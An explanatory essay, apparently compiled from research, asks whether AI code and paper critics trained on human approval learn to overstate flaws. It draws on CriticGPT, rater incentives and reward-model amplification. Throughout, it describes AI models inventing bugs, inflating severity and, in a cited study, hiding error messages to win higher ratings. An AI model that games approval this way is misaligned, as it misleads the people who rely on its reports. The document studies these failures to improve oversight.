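# Do AI critics trained on human approval learn to exaggerate the flaws they report?

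## What is an AI critic, and what does it mean for one to inflate a flaw?

An AI critic is a language model that takes a question and an answer and writes comments on the answer's flaws. The answer usually comes from another language model, and the reader is usually a person who has to decide how good the answer is. A critique is everything the critic writes about one answer. Most critiques contain several comments, each a separate claim that something is wrong, often with a quotation of the line in question. Software companies use critics to check new code before it goes into a product, and researchers have also built them for summaries and scientific papers.

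Critics exist because of a weakness in how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters, often paid contractors, compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model toward the ones they prefer. This works only to the extent that raters can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT became more accurate, its mistakes became subtler and harder for raters to spot. If raters keep missing a certain kind of error, training will not remove it and may even reward it.

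A critic points out a possible flaw, so the rater can check that flaw instead of searching for one. Finding the bug in forty lines of unfamiliar code can take most of an hour, while checking a comment that points at line 12 may take a few minutes. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this idea on summaries of short texts. The writers of some summaries had deliberately planted a misleading flaw that was hard to see. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with a critic's help and 27% of the time without it.

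*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reported something similar for CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built from GPT-4. The study used ChatGPT answers that a first rater had marked "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a rater who read its critique lowered the score substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater lowered the score that much in only 6% of cases. Some of that gap may be persuasion, since a list of alleged faults gives a rater a reason to mark the answer down whether or not the faults are real.

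### How a critic learns from approval

CriticGPT is also a well-documented example of training on ratings. The procedure runs like this:

1. For each question and answer, the researchers sample several critiques from the model.
2. Contractors compare critiques of the same answer side by side and score each one from 1 to 7 on a form.
3. The researchers fit a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the contractors' judgments of overall quality.
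4. They train the critic, by trial and error, to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

(In most of the training data the contractor had first put a bug into the answer on purpose, so at least one real flaw was known in advance.)

In the last step, the reward model scores critiques in place of the human raters, without running the code or looking anything up. It has learned which critiques tend to get high scores, and training pushes the critic to write critiques like those. This kind of training signal is an approval reward, meaning it is higher when raters like, accept or act on a critique, whether or not the critique's claims are true.

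McAleese and colleagues told contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks, meaning small complaints that do not help the reader. The six questions on the scoring form covered whether the critique caught the particular bug known in advance (which the paper calls critique-bug inclusion), whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick, whether it contained a fake problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall. None covered whether the critique made a real problem sound worse than it was.

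Critics before and after CriticGPT differed from it in how they were trained or in what they could read and run. Saunders and colleagues trained a model to imitate critiques that people had written by hand. Their model had to write a critique even when the answer was perfect, so they used separate scores to estimate whether an answer had flaws and whether a critique was worth showing. CriticGPT added human ratings in 2024. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) instead rewards a critic for how much the answer improves after a model revises it using the critique. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained for Codex, its coding product. That reviewer can open a project's whole repository and run code, whereas CriticGPT had only a question and a short answer to read. The experiment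 in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used reviewers that could do the same and write their own tests.

### Four kinds of inflation

An AI critic inflates a flaw when it reports the flaw as more certain or more serious than the evidence warrants, or invents it altogether. It can also pad a critique with trivial complaints, which makes the whole answer look worse even if each complaint is fair. A check that catches one of these problems will often miss the others, because a comment can describe a real flaw and still overstate it.

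Invention is the easiest to define. *HalluJudge* (2026) gives the example of a review comment that warns of SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a program's input, on a code change that touches no database query. A reported bug that does not exist is a hallucinated bug. It is the clearest case of a false alarm, which is any reported flaw that turns out on checking not to be real. The check is factual: read the code, or run it on an input that ought to make it fail. Enough such checks give the critic's precision, the share of its reported flaws that are real. (Recall is the share of the real flaws that it reports.)

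Even a factual check can be difficult. The CriticGPT paper includes a critique of a short encryption program, and the caption states that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug but doesn't identify which. One comment is that the program discards the authentication tag, the data that would reveal tampering, which it plainly does. Another is that the program imports its encryption library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library. The import complaint is presumably the invented one, but a rater would need to know how two Python libraries were packaged to be confident of that.

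Severity is how much harm a flaw does if nobody fixes it, and a critic can misjudge the severity of a real flaw. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. In one case, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper did not document its analysis choices well enough for outsiders to reproduce the result. The expert agreed that the details were missing but judged the comment irrelevant for this paper, because physicists at CERN keep such material inside the collaboration and nobody expects them to publish it. Reading the paper more carefully would not have exposed the mistake, which was about what the field requires.

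The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of computer security flaws from 0 to 10. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) describe a report of a real flaw in a website, which let users change their e-mail address without a password. A language model extended this to a full account takeover, which the person reporting the flaw had never claimed, and scored it 6.1. When the researchers restructured the report to separate the reporter's claims from the observed effect, the same model gave 4.2, closer to the public database's score. Both scores fall in the scale's medium band. The researchers also point out that one plausible route to severe harm is enough to support a high score, while a low score requires that no worse route exists, which a report rarely establishes.

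People also seem to agree less about how severe a flaw is than about whether it exists. When two scientists in Kim and colleagues' study rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time and on how significant it was 59.9% of the time. Part of that gap comes from the scales, since correctness was a yes-or-no question and significance had three levels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is similar for the two, at 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. Kim and colleagues prefer another such statistic, Gwet's AC1, because the ratings were so lopsided. It is 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance.

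Shen and colleagues' data suggest that critics, at least recent reviewers that can run code, more often exaggerate real defects than invent them, which makes it matter more that severity is hard to check. Three Claude models reviewed 90 small code changes, or patches, at three effort settings each, and between them rejected a correct patch 27 times. In 18 of those reviews, the main complaint was a real defect that the project's own official fix shares. In 5, it was a real defect outside what the task had asked for. In only 1 was it a defect that does not occur. The prompt told reviewers to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, so most of these reviewers gave a real defect too much weight. Language models classified the complaints, and no person validated the classifications. Two of the three authors also work at Trust My Bot, whose software uses such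 reviews.

Certainty is separate from severity. A critic can be tentative about a grave flaw ("this loop might wipe the database") or confident about a trivial one ("this variable name is definitely misspelled"). It inflates certainty when it writes "this will fail" on evidence that supports only "this might fail". The flaw may still turn out to exist, so checking a single comment may not reveal the overclaim. One way to detect it is to compare the confidence expressed across many comments with how often they are right. If only seven in ten "will fail" comments hold up, the wording is too strong.

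Another way is to look at the evidence a comment gives. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch included a concrete input and its output, or a command the reviewer had run and its result. CriticGPT could not run anything, so it based its unqualified assertions on reading alone. Readers can easily miss the difference because hallucinated review comments often sound persuasive and authoritative, as *ConceptRM* (2026) notes from earlier work. Junior developers may accept these comments, and senior developers have to spend time disproving them.

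Padding needs yet another check, because every comment in a padded critique may be true, modest and correctly labelled as minor. The cost falls on the reader's time. Trębacz and colleagues put the value of a reported flaw as

$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

where p is the probability that the report is correct, S is the cost that a correct report saves, V is the cost of a person checking it, and F is the damage from a false alarm. Suppose the comment is certain to be correct. The last term vanishes, and what remains is the saving minus the cost of checking, which is negative for anything trivial enough. Their example is a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook. Such a complaint would count in a critic's favour on any test of truth, so a checker has to ask whether it was worth reading. The answer also depends on who is reading, since a typo in published documentation may well deserve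 a comment.

### The startswith() critique

McAleese and colleagues print one critique in their appendix that mixes a serious finding with several of these faults. The task was to write a Python function that takes a file path and returns the opened file, but refuses any file outside the folder /safedir. GPT-4's program converts the path to its full form and raises an error unless Python's startswith() finds that it begins with "/safedir". If the path passes, the program opens the file in read-only mode. If the file won't open, it prints a message and returns nothing.

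CriticGPT's first comment correctly describes the startswith() test as insecure. The path /safedir_private/keys.txt is outside the permitted folder but begins with the same eight characters, so the program allows access to the file. The comment also mentions symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to files elsewhere, and the test lets those through too. CriticGPT suggests using Python's commonpath(), which compares paths folder by folder. This fixes the problem with similarly named folders, but it does not stop symbolic links unless the program also resolves them. Strong language is justified here because the code fails the task's one security requirement, which was to keep users out of other folders.

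According to the next comment, read-only access ignores uses that need writing, and opening files "without a specific mode" could create vulnerabilities. The first objection is a nitpick, since the task doesn't mention writing. The security warning identifies no attack and misdescribes the code, which does specify a mode. That mode is read-only, which lets a caller do the least damage.

CriticGPT then criticizes the error handling. According to its comment, printing the error can expose sensitive details, and catching every kind of error can lead to "undefined behavior or security risks". It is true that raw error messages can leak information if strangers can read them, and that a function that returns nothing after any failure hides the cause from its caller. But nothing in the task suggests that strangers will see the output, and the behaviour is defined, since the function prints a message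 and returns nothing. A fair comment would have treated this as a matter of style.

The critique ends with the statement that "these issues must be addressed", which covers the two ordinary design choices as well as the actual security hole. A rater who believed that statement would count three security problems in a program that has one.

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge this. They write in the caption that CriticGPT catches a vulnerability but overstates the severity of the other issues, and they introduce the samples by saying that the model "does occasionally overstate the severity of issues". OpenAI's public announcement shows the same program with only the startswith() comment.

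They give no estimate of frequency beyond "occasionally." They found fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs in CriticGPT's critiques than in ChatGPT's, but they had no comparable figure for overstated severity because the rating form had no question about it. The appendix also has no critique of the same program from a model without CriticGPT's training. The example therefore shows that a critic trained on ratings can inflate severity, but not whether training on ratings caused it to.

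## Why would rewarding human approval teach a critic to overstate?

Training on human ratings gives a reason to expect overstated severity, because raters can easily check only some of the claims in a critique. Serious findings earn better ratings than minor ones, so raters will reward some exaggerated findings as if they were serious, and training makes whatever earned the reward more common. If raters miss exaggerations often enough, the critic will increasingly describe small flaws as big ones, even without any intention to deceive.

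This argument is an inference that McAleese and colleagues don't make in the CriticGPT paper, though they come close. They warn that optimizing strongly against systematic flaws in human evaluation could produce dangerous behaviour, but their warning is about the models that critics help people judge. They also concede that critics may bring new biases into the ratings. They don't explain the overstated severity in their own samples.

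Apparently nobody has argued that rewarding approval would teach a critic to exaggerate severity in particular. The closest published concern comes from Saunders and colleagues (2022), who found that raters reported more flaws in a summary when they saw AI critiques of it. The researchers could not tell from the count alone whether the raters had found real flaws or accepted bad critiques. They list as a limitation that misleading critiques of good answers may be indistinguishable from good critiques of poor ones. Exaggerated severity is harder for a rater to catch than an invented flaw, because the rater checks the critic's claim and does find something wrong. They also say that their critic is unlikely to produce a critique no person would have written, because it learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI later used to train CriticGPT, removes that restraint.

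### How well the premises hold

A rater can usually check that a flaw exists more easily than how much it matters. In the /safedir program, the rater can see at once the statement that prints error messages, but to judge the security warning about it, the rater has to imagine who would read the output. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs because of a related difficulty. Without a known bug, raters "may struggle to validate the correctness of free-form critiques" that make obscure claims. Their contractors agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned a known bug than on whether it contained nitpicks, and they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, which is the judgment the reward model learned from.

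In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally analyzed RLHF when raters see only part of what happened. In their main example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. A rater who sees a clean log and assumes nothing went wrong gives it a higher score than an assistant that let the error show. They prove that, under their assumptions, when RLHF settles on a policy that isn't truly optimal, the policy makes its performance look better than it is, accepts some loss to make a good impression, or both. They call the first behavior deceptive inflation, though it concerns how a model presents its own work, not the flaws it reports in someone else's.

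Their proof doesn't carry over directly to critics. It assumes that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world, and they explicitly exclude the case in which the model itself tells the rater what happened. Critics fall under that excluded case, because a critic's comment is a large part of the rater's evidence. Dropping the assumption would presumably make the problem worse.

The rating rules suggest that critics get more reward for reporting serious flaws. A contractor who followed CriticGPT's instructions would give a believable report of a serious bug more credit than a nitpick. Saunders and colleagues had raters label each flaw minor, medium, major or critical, and meant each level to be about twice as severe as the one before. A critic rewarded in proportion to those labels would get about eight times as much reward for a critical flaw as for a minor one. Saunders and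 colleagues never trained a critic that way, but they suspected that the model they used to score critiques favoured nitpicks, and suggested training one that predicts severity instead. That is a sensible fix for nitpicking, but it would also tie the critic's reward to the severity label.

Neither group measured how many rating points a graver tone adds to the same comment. The effect would depend on the rating form. In one sample that Saunders and colleagues print, a rater marked as helpful the comment that "principals" should be "principles". The question allowed only yes or no, so more alarming language could not have raised the rating of this spelling correction. CriticGPT's seven-point scale leaves plenty of room for a serious-sounding comment to score higher than a modest one.

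Raters almost certainly miss some overstatements, so the important question is what share they miss. Most of the evidence on this concerns answers rather than critiques. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that raters' error rate in judging programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after the model that wrote the programs was trained on human approval.

The claim that training amplifies whatever pays has a proof behind it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied the tendency of chatbots to agree with a user's false belief, but their main result holds for any trait that a response either has or lacks. Let *r* be the score from the reward model. For critiques, the trait would be overstated severity, and their condition would read

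$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{overstated}] > \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{accurate}]$$

where both averages are over critiques that the model would write before training. When the left side is larger, light training makes overstatement more common, and when it is smaller, light training makes overstatement rarer. (The result assumes an idealized training process that finds the exact optimum.) The size of the shift also depends on how varied the critic was to begin with. If it overstates in a share *p* of critiques, the shift is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so a critic that never overstated before training would have nothing to amplify.

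### When does overstating pay?

Suppose a critic has found a real but minor flaw. Calling it minor earns a reward of *a*. Calling it critical earns *b* if the rater believes the label and costs *d* if the rater catches the exaggeration, which happens with probability *c*. On average the exaggerated comment earns (1 − *c*)*b* − *cd*, so exaggerating pays when

$$(1-c)\,b - c\,d > a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c < \frac{b-a}{b+d}$$

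With *a* = 0.4, *b* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, so the critic gains by exaggerating if raters catch fewer than 40% of exaggerations. If they catch 30%, an exaggerated comment gets an average reward of 0.55, compared with 0.4 for an honest one. If they catch 50%, the average falls to 0.25.

These numbers are invented, and no published study has measured *a*, *b* or *d* for a critic. They are still useful for seeing which changes to the rating rules matter:

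| What the raters do | *a* | *b* | *d* | Exaggerating pays if raters catch fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Give more credit for honest minor comments | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Punish exaggeration three times as hard | 0.4 | 1 | 1.5 | 24% |
| Give no credit when they catch an exaggeration | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Score the flaw as minor when they catch an exaggeration | 0.4 | 1 | −0.4 | 100% |

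(The harder punishment has a cost of its own, since it also discourages a critic from reporting a grave flaw it is unsure about.)

The last row shows the biggest difference between exaggerating a flaw and inventing one. A rater who finds that a bug doesn't exist has nothing to reward. But a "critical" flaw that turns out to be minor is still a real flaw, and it seems natural to give the critic the credit it would have earned for describing it correctly. The critic then loses nothing when it is caught, so exaggerating raises its expected reward unless raters catch every exaggeration.

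CriticGPT's rating form may have pushed contractors somewhat toward rewarding overstatement. It had no question about overstated severity, so a contractor who noticed an exaggerated label could reflect that only in the overall score. How much contractors lowered the score for exaggeration is unknown.

### What sets the catch rate

The probability *c* is the share of comments a rater checks multiplied by the chance that a check exposes an exaggeration when there is one. A rater who checks half the comments and detects 70% of the exaggerations among them catches 35% of all exaggerations, which is below the 40% threshold even though each check is fairly reliable.

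Raters have limited time, so they check only some of a critic's claims. CriticGPT's contractors compared three model critiques and one of their own for each piece of code. If each model critique made four comments, CriticGPT's average in its standard setting, a contractor had twelve model claims to assess, which would take an hour at five minutes each. A hurried rater can check the claims that look doubtful and accept the confident ones, but is then even less likely to catch overstatement in those, where checking is most needed.

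Raters are less likely to catch exaggeration on harder tasks. In a short script, a rater can often see that a warning is overblown, but in a large project the effect of a flaw may depend on code she has never read, and she may still be unsure after a thorough check. For example, she can run a function to see whether it mishandles an empty list, but to judge whether that matters she needs to know whether anything ever passes it one.

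During training, the critic's reward comes from a reward model that predicts the raters' judgments. When raters would catch an overstatement, the critic's reward falls only to the extent that the reward model has learned to predict this from the text alone. Words such as "vulnerability" and "must be addressed" are easy to recognize, but judging whether they are justified takes some understanding of the code.

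*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives some reason to expect reward models to rely too much on such cues. It used pairs of answers built to isolate particular surface features, and compared people's choices with those of trained preference models, which developers use as reward models. The features correlated with the models' preferences at 0.36 and with people's at −0.12, so people, if anything, slightly disliked the features the models favoured. Across all the features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The study tested answers to ordinary questions, and nobody has published the same test for a grave tone in critiques.

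CriticGPT's training data may have made alarming language a stronger predictor of high scores. Most of that data contained inserted bugs, which McAleese and colleagues found were more severe on average than the ones ChatGPT made by itself. Alarm is often justified in data like that, so a reward model could learn to associate it with high scores even if raters made no mistakes.

Suppose raters catch 60% of exaggerations, well above the 40% threshold. If the reward model reflects only half of those catches in its scores, the critic trains as though raters caught 30%, and exaggerating raises its expected reward. Raters would have to catch 80% to bring the effective rate back up to the threshold.

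### Why more training can make it worse

In the model so far, every exaggeration is equally easy to catch. In practice, some are blatant and others would fool almost anyone, and heavy training weeds out the first kind and reinforces the second.

In Shapira and colleagues' idealized account, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the training. For example, a critic might exaggerate half the minor flaws it reports, with the exaggerations split evenly between a kind that raters always catch, which earns −0.5, and a kind they never catch, which earns 1. The overall catch rate is 50%, above the threshold, and the average exaggeration earns 0.25, compared with 0.4 for an honest comment. Light training (β = 0.3) reduces exaggeration only slightly, from 50% of the comments to 49.5%. Training ten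 times as strong (β = 3) instead raises it to 75%, and about 99% of those exaggerations are the kind raters never catch.

This depends on whether the reward model can tell the two kinds apart from their wording. If it gives every exaggeration the same average score of 0.25, training reduces all of them, however strong the optimization is. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that a few responses with very high rewards can reverse the direction of drift when optimization is strong. For a critic, the catch rate that developers measure before training may therefore overestimate how many exaggerations raters catch afterwards, because the exaggerations that survive are the ones that raters found hardest to spot.

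### Relabelling and discounting

The model makes two further predictions, and as far as the published record shows, nobody has tested either of them.

Penalizing nitpicks can also encourage exaggeration. Suppose a developer tells raters to mark down trivial comments, so that an honest minor comment now earns the critic −0.2 instead of 0.4. The developer hopes the critic will drop such comments, which earns it zero. But the critic can also keep the comment and call it critical. Exaggerating earns more than staying silent when (1 − *c*)*b* − *cd* is above zero, which means raters catch fewer than *b*/(*b* + *d*), or 67%, of exaggerations. Before the penalty, the limit was 40%, because exaggerating had to earn more than the 0.4 for an honest comment. If raters actually catch 50%, the critic earned more by reporting small flaws as small before the penalty, but now earns more by reporting them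 as serious.

A rater who catches a relabelled nitpick might apply the nitpick penalty as well as the exaggeration penalty, making *d* 0.7. That would lower the limit to 59%, still well above 40%. A nitpick penalty is therefore safest when raters also grade severity and catch most exaggerations.

CriticGPT's comment about read-only mode in the /safedir program looks like a relabelled nitpick. But one comment isn't evidence of a trend. A fair test would compare severity labels from the same critic trained with and without the penalty.

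The other prediction is that inflated labels eventually stop working. Suppose one flaw in five is truly critical and the critic calls all of them critical. If a critical flaw is worth 1 and a minor one 0.4, a rater who has learned this values each flaw labeled critical at the average, 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. With *b* down to 0.52, exaggeration raises the critic's reward only if raters catch fewer than about 12% of exaggerations. Discounting therefore removes most of the incentive to exaggerate, but the rater can no longer tell from the label which of five flaws to fix first, and the critic's reward for a truly critical finding is at most 0.52.

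In a classic 1982 model of biased advice by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, an informed adviser sends a message to a decision-maker. The adviser faces no penalty for lying, and both know that the adviser wants the decision to go further in one direction than the decision-maker does. Exact reports aren't credible, because if the decision-maker believed them, the adviser would distort every one. The adviser can still convey broad categories, but fewer of them as the bias grows, and when the bias is large enough the messages carry no information. By analogy, a four-level severity scale might shrink to two usable levels and then to none. The analogy is loose because a critic in training can lose reward for exaggerating and doesn't reason about how raters will respond.

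Raters can discount a critic's exaggeration only if they know its habits. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal rater who knew exactly how a model behaves would give accurate feedback on average, even with a partial view, but they call that case unrealistic. CriticGPT's contractors didn't know which source wrote each critique, so they couldn't learn that one critic's "critical" meant less than another's. A programmer who uses the same review tool every day can more easily learn to discount its claims, but this affects the critic only if the developer collects new ratings and trains on them, as OpenAI did over several months for CriticGPT.

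### What if raters do check?

The best objection to this argument is that training on approval also discourages overstatement. A rater who investigates a "critical" bug and finds that it affects nothing will think less of the critique, and training on her ratings will make such claims rarer. If raters catch exaggeration often enough, the same procedure teaches a critic to be modest about the flaws it reports.

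Shapira and colleagues found that approval-based rewards can either increase or reduce sycophancy. They used public reward models to score answers to questions in which the user had stated a false belief. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on those where correction had scored higher. Nobody has published an equivalent count for critiques, so the share of cases in which raters favour overstatement could be larger or smaller than 30–40%.

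Even if raters only occasionally catch exaggerations, accurate critiques may get higher average scores if raters reject those exaggerations strongly enough. Reward models commonly convert the rate at which raters prefer one response over another into a difference in scores using the log odds, which give very lopsided preferences extra weight. Suppose raters prefer the exaggerated critique 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, and reject it 99% of the time in the tenth, where the exaggeration is blatant. The exaggerated critique wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average advantage in log odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, so the accurate critique gets the higher average score. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen when the reward model's form fits the raters' preferences.

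AI critics don't always err by objecting too much, either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) had one model propose an answer and another decide whether to agree with it. In every pairing of models, the critic endorsed wrong answers more often than it objected to right ones, though the difference was small in one pairing. On Code Contests, a set of competition programming problems, unfounded objections made up 3.0% to 10.7% of cases. The paper advises judges to treat an objection as evidence to check, which in the terms of the model means raising *c*. It doesn't report whether the critics exaggerated the real flaws they found.

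The objection is strongest for invented bugs. They are easier to check than exaggerated severity, and CriticGPT's form included a question about them, so raters probably had a good chance of catching them and penalized them heavily when they did. Raters were probably less likely to catch exaggerated severity and probably penalized it less. The same training could therefore make a critic more honest about whether flaws exist but less honest about how much they matter.

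## What happened to invented bugs and nitpicks when a critic was trained on human ratings?

The 2024 CriticGPT study is still the best-documented test of how human ratings affect a critic, and the ratings seem to have made the critic more accurate about whether flaws exist. Contractors found fewer hallucinated bugs and fewer nitpicks in CriticGPT's critiques than in ChatGPT's, which contradicts the claim that approval training always adds false flaws. But CriticGPT still invented far more bugs than people did. OpenAI also paired it with a search procedure that could catch more real flaws by allowing more false ones.

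### The rating form

The table lists the form's six questions and what the lowest and highest scores meant. On the first five, a score of 4 meant "I'm unsure".

| What the contractor judged | A score of 1 | A score of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the critique mention the known bug? | definitely missed | definitely included |
| Does it miss any clear and severe problem? | missing problems | all problems mentioned |
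| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | no | yes |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | no | yes |
| How concise is it? | very wordy | very concise |
| How good is it overall, relative to the others? | the worst critique | the best critique |

Only the scores in the last row trained the reward model, so a fake problem counted against the critic only as much as the contractor chose to lower that score for it. McAleese and colleagues compare a critique that correctly explains a serious bug but adds a false claim with one that makes two minor complaints. They call the first "partly incorrect but arguably more useful". A contractor who agreed would give the critique with the invented flaw the higher overall score.

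The question about fake problems was thus a measurement and didn't directly affect training. So if CriticGPT invented fewer bugs, the contractors' overall preferences must have discouraged inventing them to some degree, at least compared with whatever ChatGPT had learned from.

The measurement is rough because a critique with one fake problem counts the same as a critique with five, and a fake problem counts only if the contractor recognizes it as fake. To reduce noise, the researchers compared scores only between critiques of the same code, since contractors rated more consistently within a comparison than across comparisons. More experienced reviewers also rechecked some of each contractor's work (14% of tasks for the median contractor).

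### CriticGPT against ChatGPT and against people

People working alone wrote critiques with by far the fewest nitpicks and hallucinated bugs, and ChatGPT's critiques had the most. CriticGPT's rates were substantially lower than ChatGPT's but still much higher than people's, and McAleese and colleagues list the high absolute rate among the study's limitations. They also tested teams, in which a contractor edited CriticGPT's critique. The teams' rates fell between those of CriticGPT and people working alone.

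On real ChatGPT errors that an earlier rater had caught, contractors also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time, counting ties as half. The paper gives a 69% interval of 59.6% to 65.8%, about one standard error each way. A 95% interval would run from roughly 57% to 69%, still clearly above an even split. OpenAI attributes the preference partly to CriticGPT producing fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems.

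The contractors may not have cared much about invented bugs, since they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time even though the human critiques contained far fewer of them. Presumably they valued coverage more than accuracy, because people working alone made fewer comments and missed more problems.

Teams of humans working with CriticGPT are a better test of whether contractors penalized invented bugs, since the teams' critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's but contained fewer hallucinated ones. If contractors had penalized invented bugs heavily, they should have liked the teams' critiques more. They preferred the teams' critiques to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for CriticGPT's. This comparison is indirect and the intervals overlap, so it doesn't show that contractors were indifferent to invented bugs. But having fewer of them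 didn't visibly raise the overall score, which was used to train the critic.

OpenAI had also trained the baseline, ChatGPT, on human ratings, mostly of ordinary answers. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model before this training. The study therefore shows that training on ratings of critiques produced a more accurate critic than training on ratings of chat answers. It doesn't show whether either kind of training made the model more or less prone to inventing flaws than it was at the checkpoint.

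### Writing less and getting more right

Some of CriticGPT's improvement may have come from writing less. McAleese and colleagues found throughout the project that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug, and that models that hallucinated more also caught more real bugs. Each additional comment can identify a real problem or report a false one.

Suppose, for illustration, that one comment in ten is invented. A critique with two comments would then contain at least one invented problem 19% of the time, one with four comments 34%, and one with six 47%. The form recorded only whether a critique contained any invented problem, so a critic could cut its measured rate by more than half by shortening its critiques from six comments to two, even if one comment in ten was still invented.

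McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT as "more conservative" after training on ratings, before OpenAI added the search procedure. Its critiques were much more precise than ChatGPT's, but they could be less comprehensive on real errors. The researchers attribute the lost coverage to this caution and to the smaller amount of computation used to train CriticGPT. They also found that it left out many types of error that were rare in its training data, which came mostly from code with deliberately inserted bugs, so part of its apparent restraint came from the narrow range of errors it had learned to report.

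However, brevity can't explain the whole improvement. The production version of ChatGPT had much more training than CriticGPT, so the researchers trained another ChatGPT on a subset of the ordinary data for about as long as CriticGPT. On real errors, CriticGPT without search had higher precision and higher recall than this model. If it had only learned to write less, it would have gained precision and lost recall.

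This is the study's strongest evidence that ratings of critiques can teach accuracy. But most contractors knew about at least one real bug in the code and could check critiques for it, an advantage that an ordinary approval reward lacks. The few critics that OpenAI trained only on ratings of unmodified code did much worse.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

OpenAI's researchers wanted some of the lost coverage back, and they got it without retraining the critic. Their method, Force Sampling Beam Search, makes the model write more comments than it would by itself and then uses the reward model to choose among the results. It relies on the format of the critiques, in which every comment follows a highlight, meaning a quoted passage of the answer. The search runs as follows:

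1. The program inserts the marker that opens a quotation, so the model has to pick a passage and comment on it. The model writes four versions of the critique.
2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end of each surviving critique, including any closing paragraph without a highlight, and opens another quotation. The model has to find something else to comment on, and writes four continuations of each critique, eight in all.
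4. The program keeps the best two again and repeats the process, for four rounds altogether. This produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
5. The program picks the final critique from all 28, including the short ones from the first round.

In the last step it chooses the critique with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h$$

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of highlights and λ is a bonus for each highlight. The researchers set λ by hand.

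The bonus, λ, is the largest drop in reward score that the search will accept for one more highlight. Suppose one critique has two highlights and a reward score of 1.0, and another has four highlights and a score of 0.7 because the two extra highlights lower it. The short critique wins by 1.2 to 1.1 if λ is 0.1, but the long one wins by 1.5 to 1.4 if λ is 0.2. The two tie at λ = 0.15, and above that the search picks the long critique despite its lower reward score.

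The researchers tried four values of the bonus λ, which produced critiques with two, three, four and five highlights on average. The paper's standard CriticGPT uses the third. Higher bonuses consistently gave more comprehensive critiques but also more spurious claims, meaning hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. ChatGPT did better with the same search and reward model, but it couldn't reach as much of the useful range as CriticGPT.

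McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting was best. To test this properly, they would have had to collect a separate set of ratings of ChatGPT's answers at each setting and see which set trained the best model, which they considered too expensive. Their standard setting is therefore a reasonable guess about how many false flaws a rater can tolerate, and nobody has published that test.

The search works only if the reward model can tell sound comments from spurious ones to some extent, and there is separate evidence that it can. In their test on answers rated "flawless", the researchers also used the reward model's scores to decide which answers to recheck. Choosing the answers whose critiques scored highly raised the chance of finding a real problem and lowered the rate of hallucinations. So the scores of a reward model trained only to judge overall quality do partly reflect whether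 a reported flaw exists.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) treats the tradeoff between recall and precision as settled. It credits the CriticGPT study with showing "the precision cost of a louder critic" and reports a false-positive rate next to every recall figure. It also cites a 2025 result that combining several reviews of the same code change raised F1, a measure that balances precision and recall, by up to 43.67%. This suggests that more computation can soften the tradeoff, and Force Sampling Beam Search uses extra computation for the same purpose.

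### Did severity get worse?

These results don't show whether CriticGPT exaggerated more or less after training. The nitpick rate could have fallen because the critic learned to leave out trivial comments, or because it presented them as serious and contractors believed it. The more conservative critiques suggest the first explanation but don't rule out the second.

The search may also be partly responsible for the overstatement in the /safedir critique. That critique probably came from the version with search, which is what McAleese and colleagues mean by CriticGPT unless they specify otherwise. After the sound comment about startswith(), the search would have made the model quote another passage and criticize it, whether or not any important problem remained. The critique's two weak comments are consistent with this explanation.

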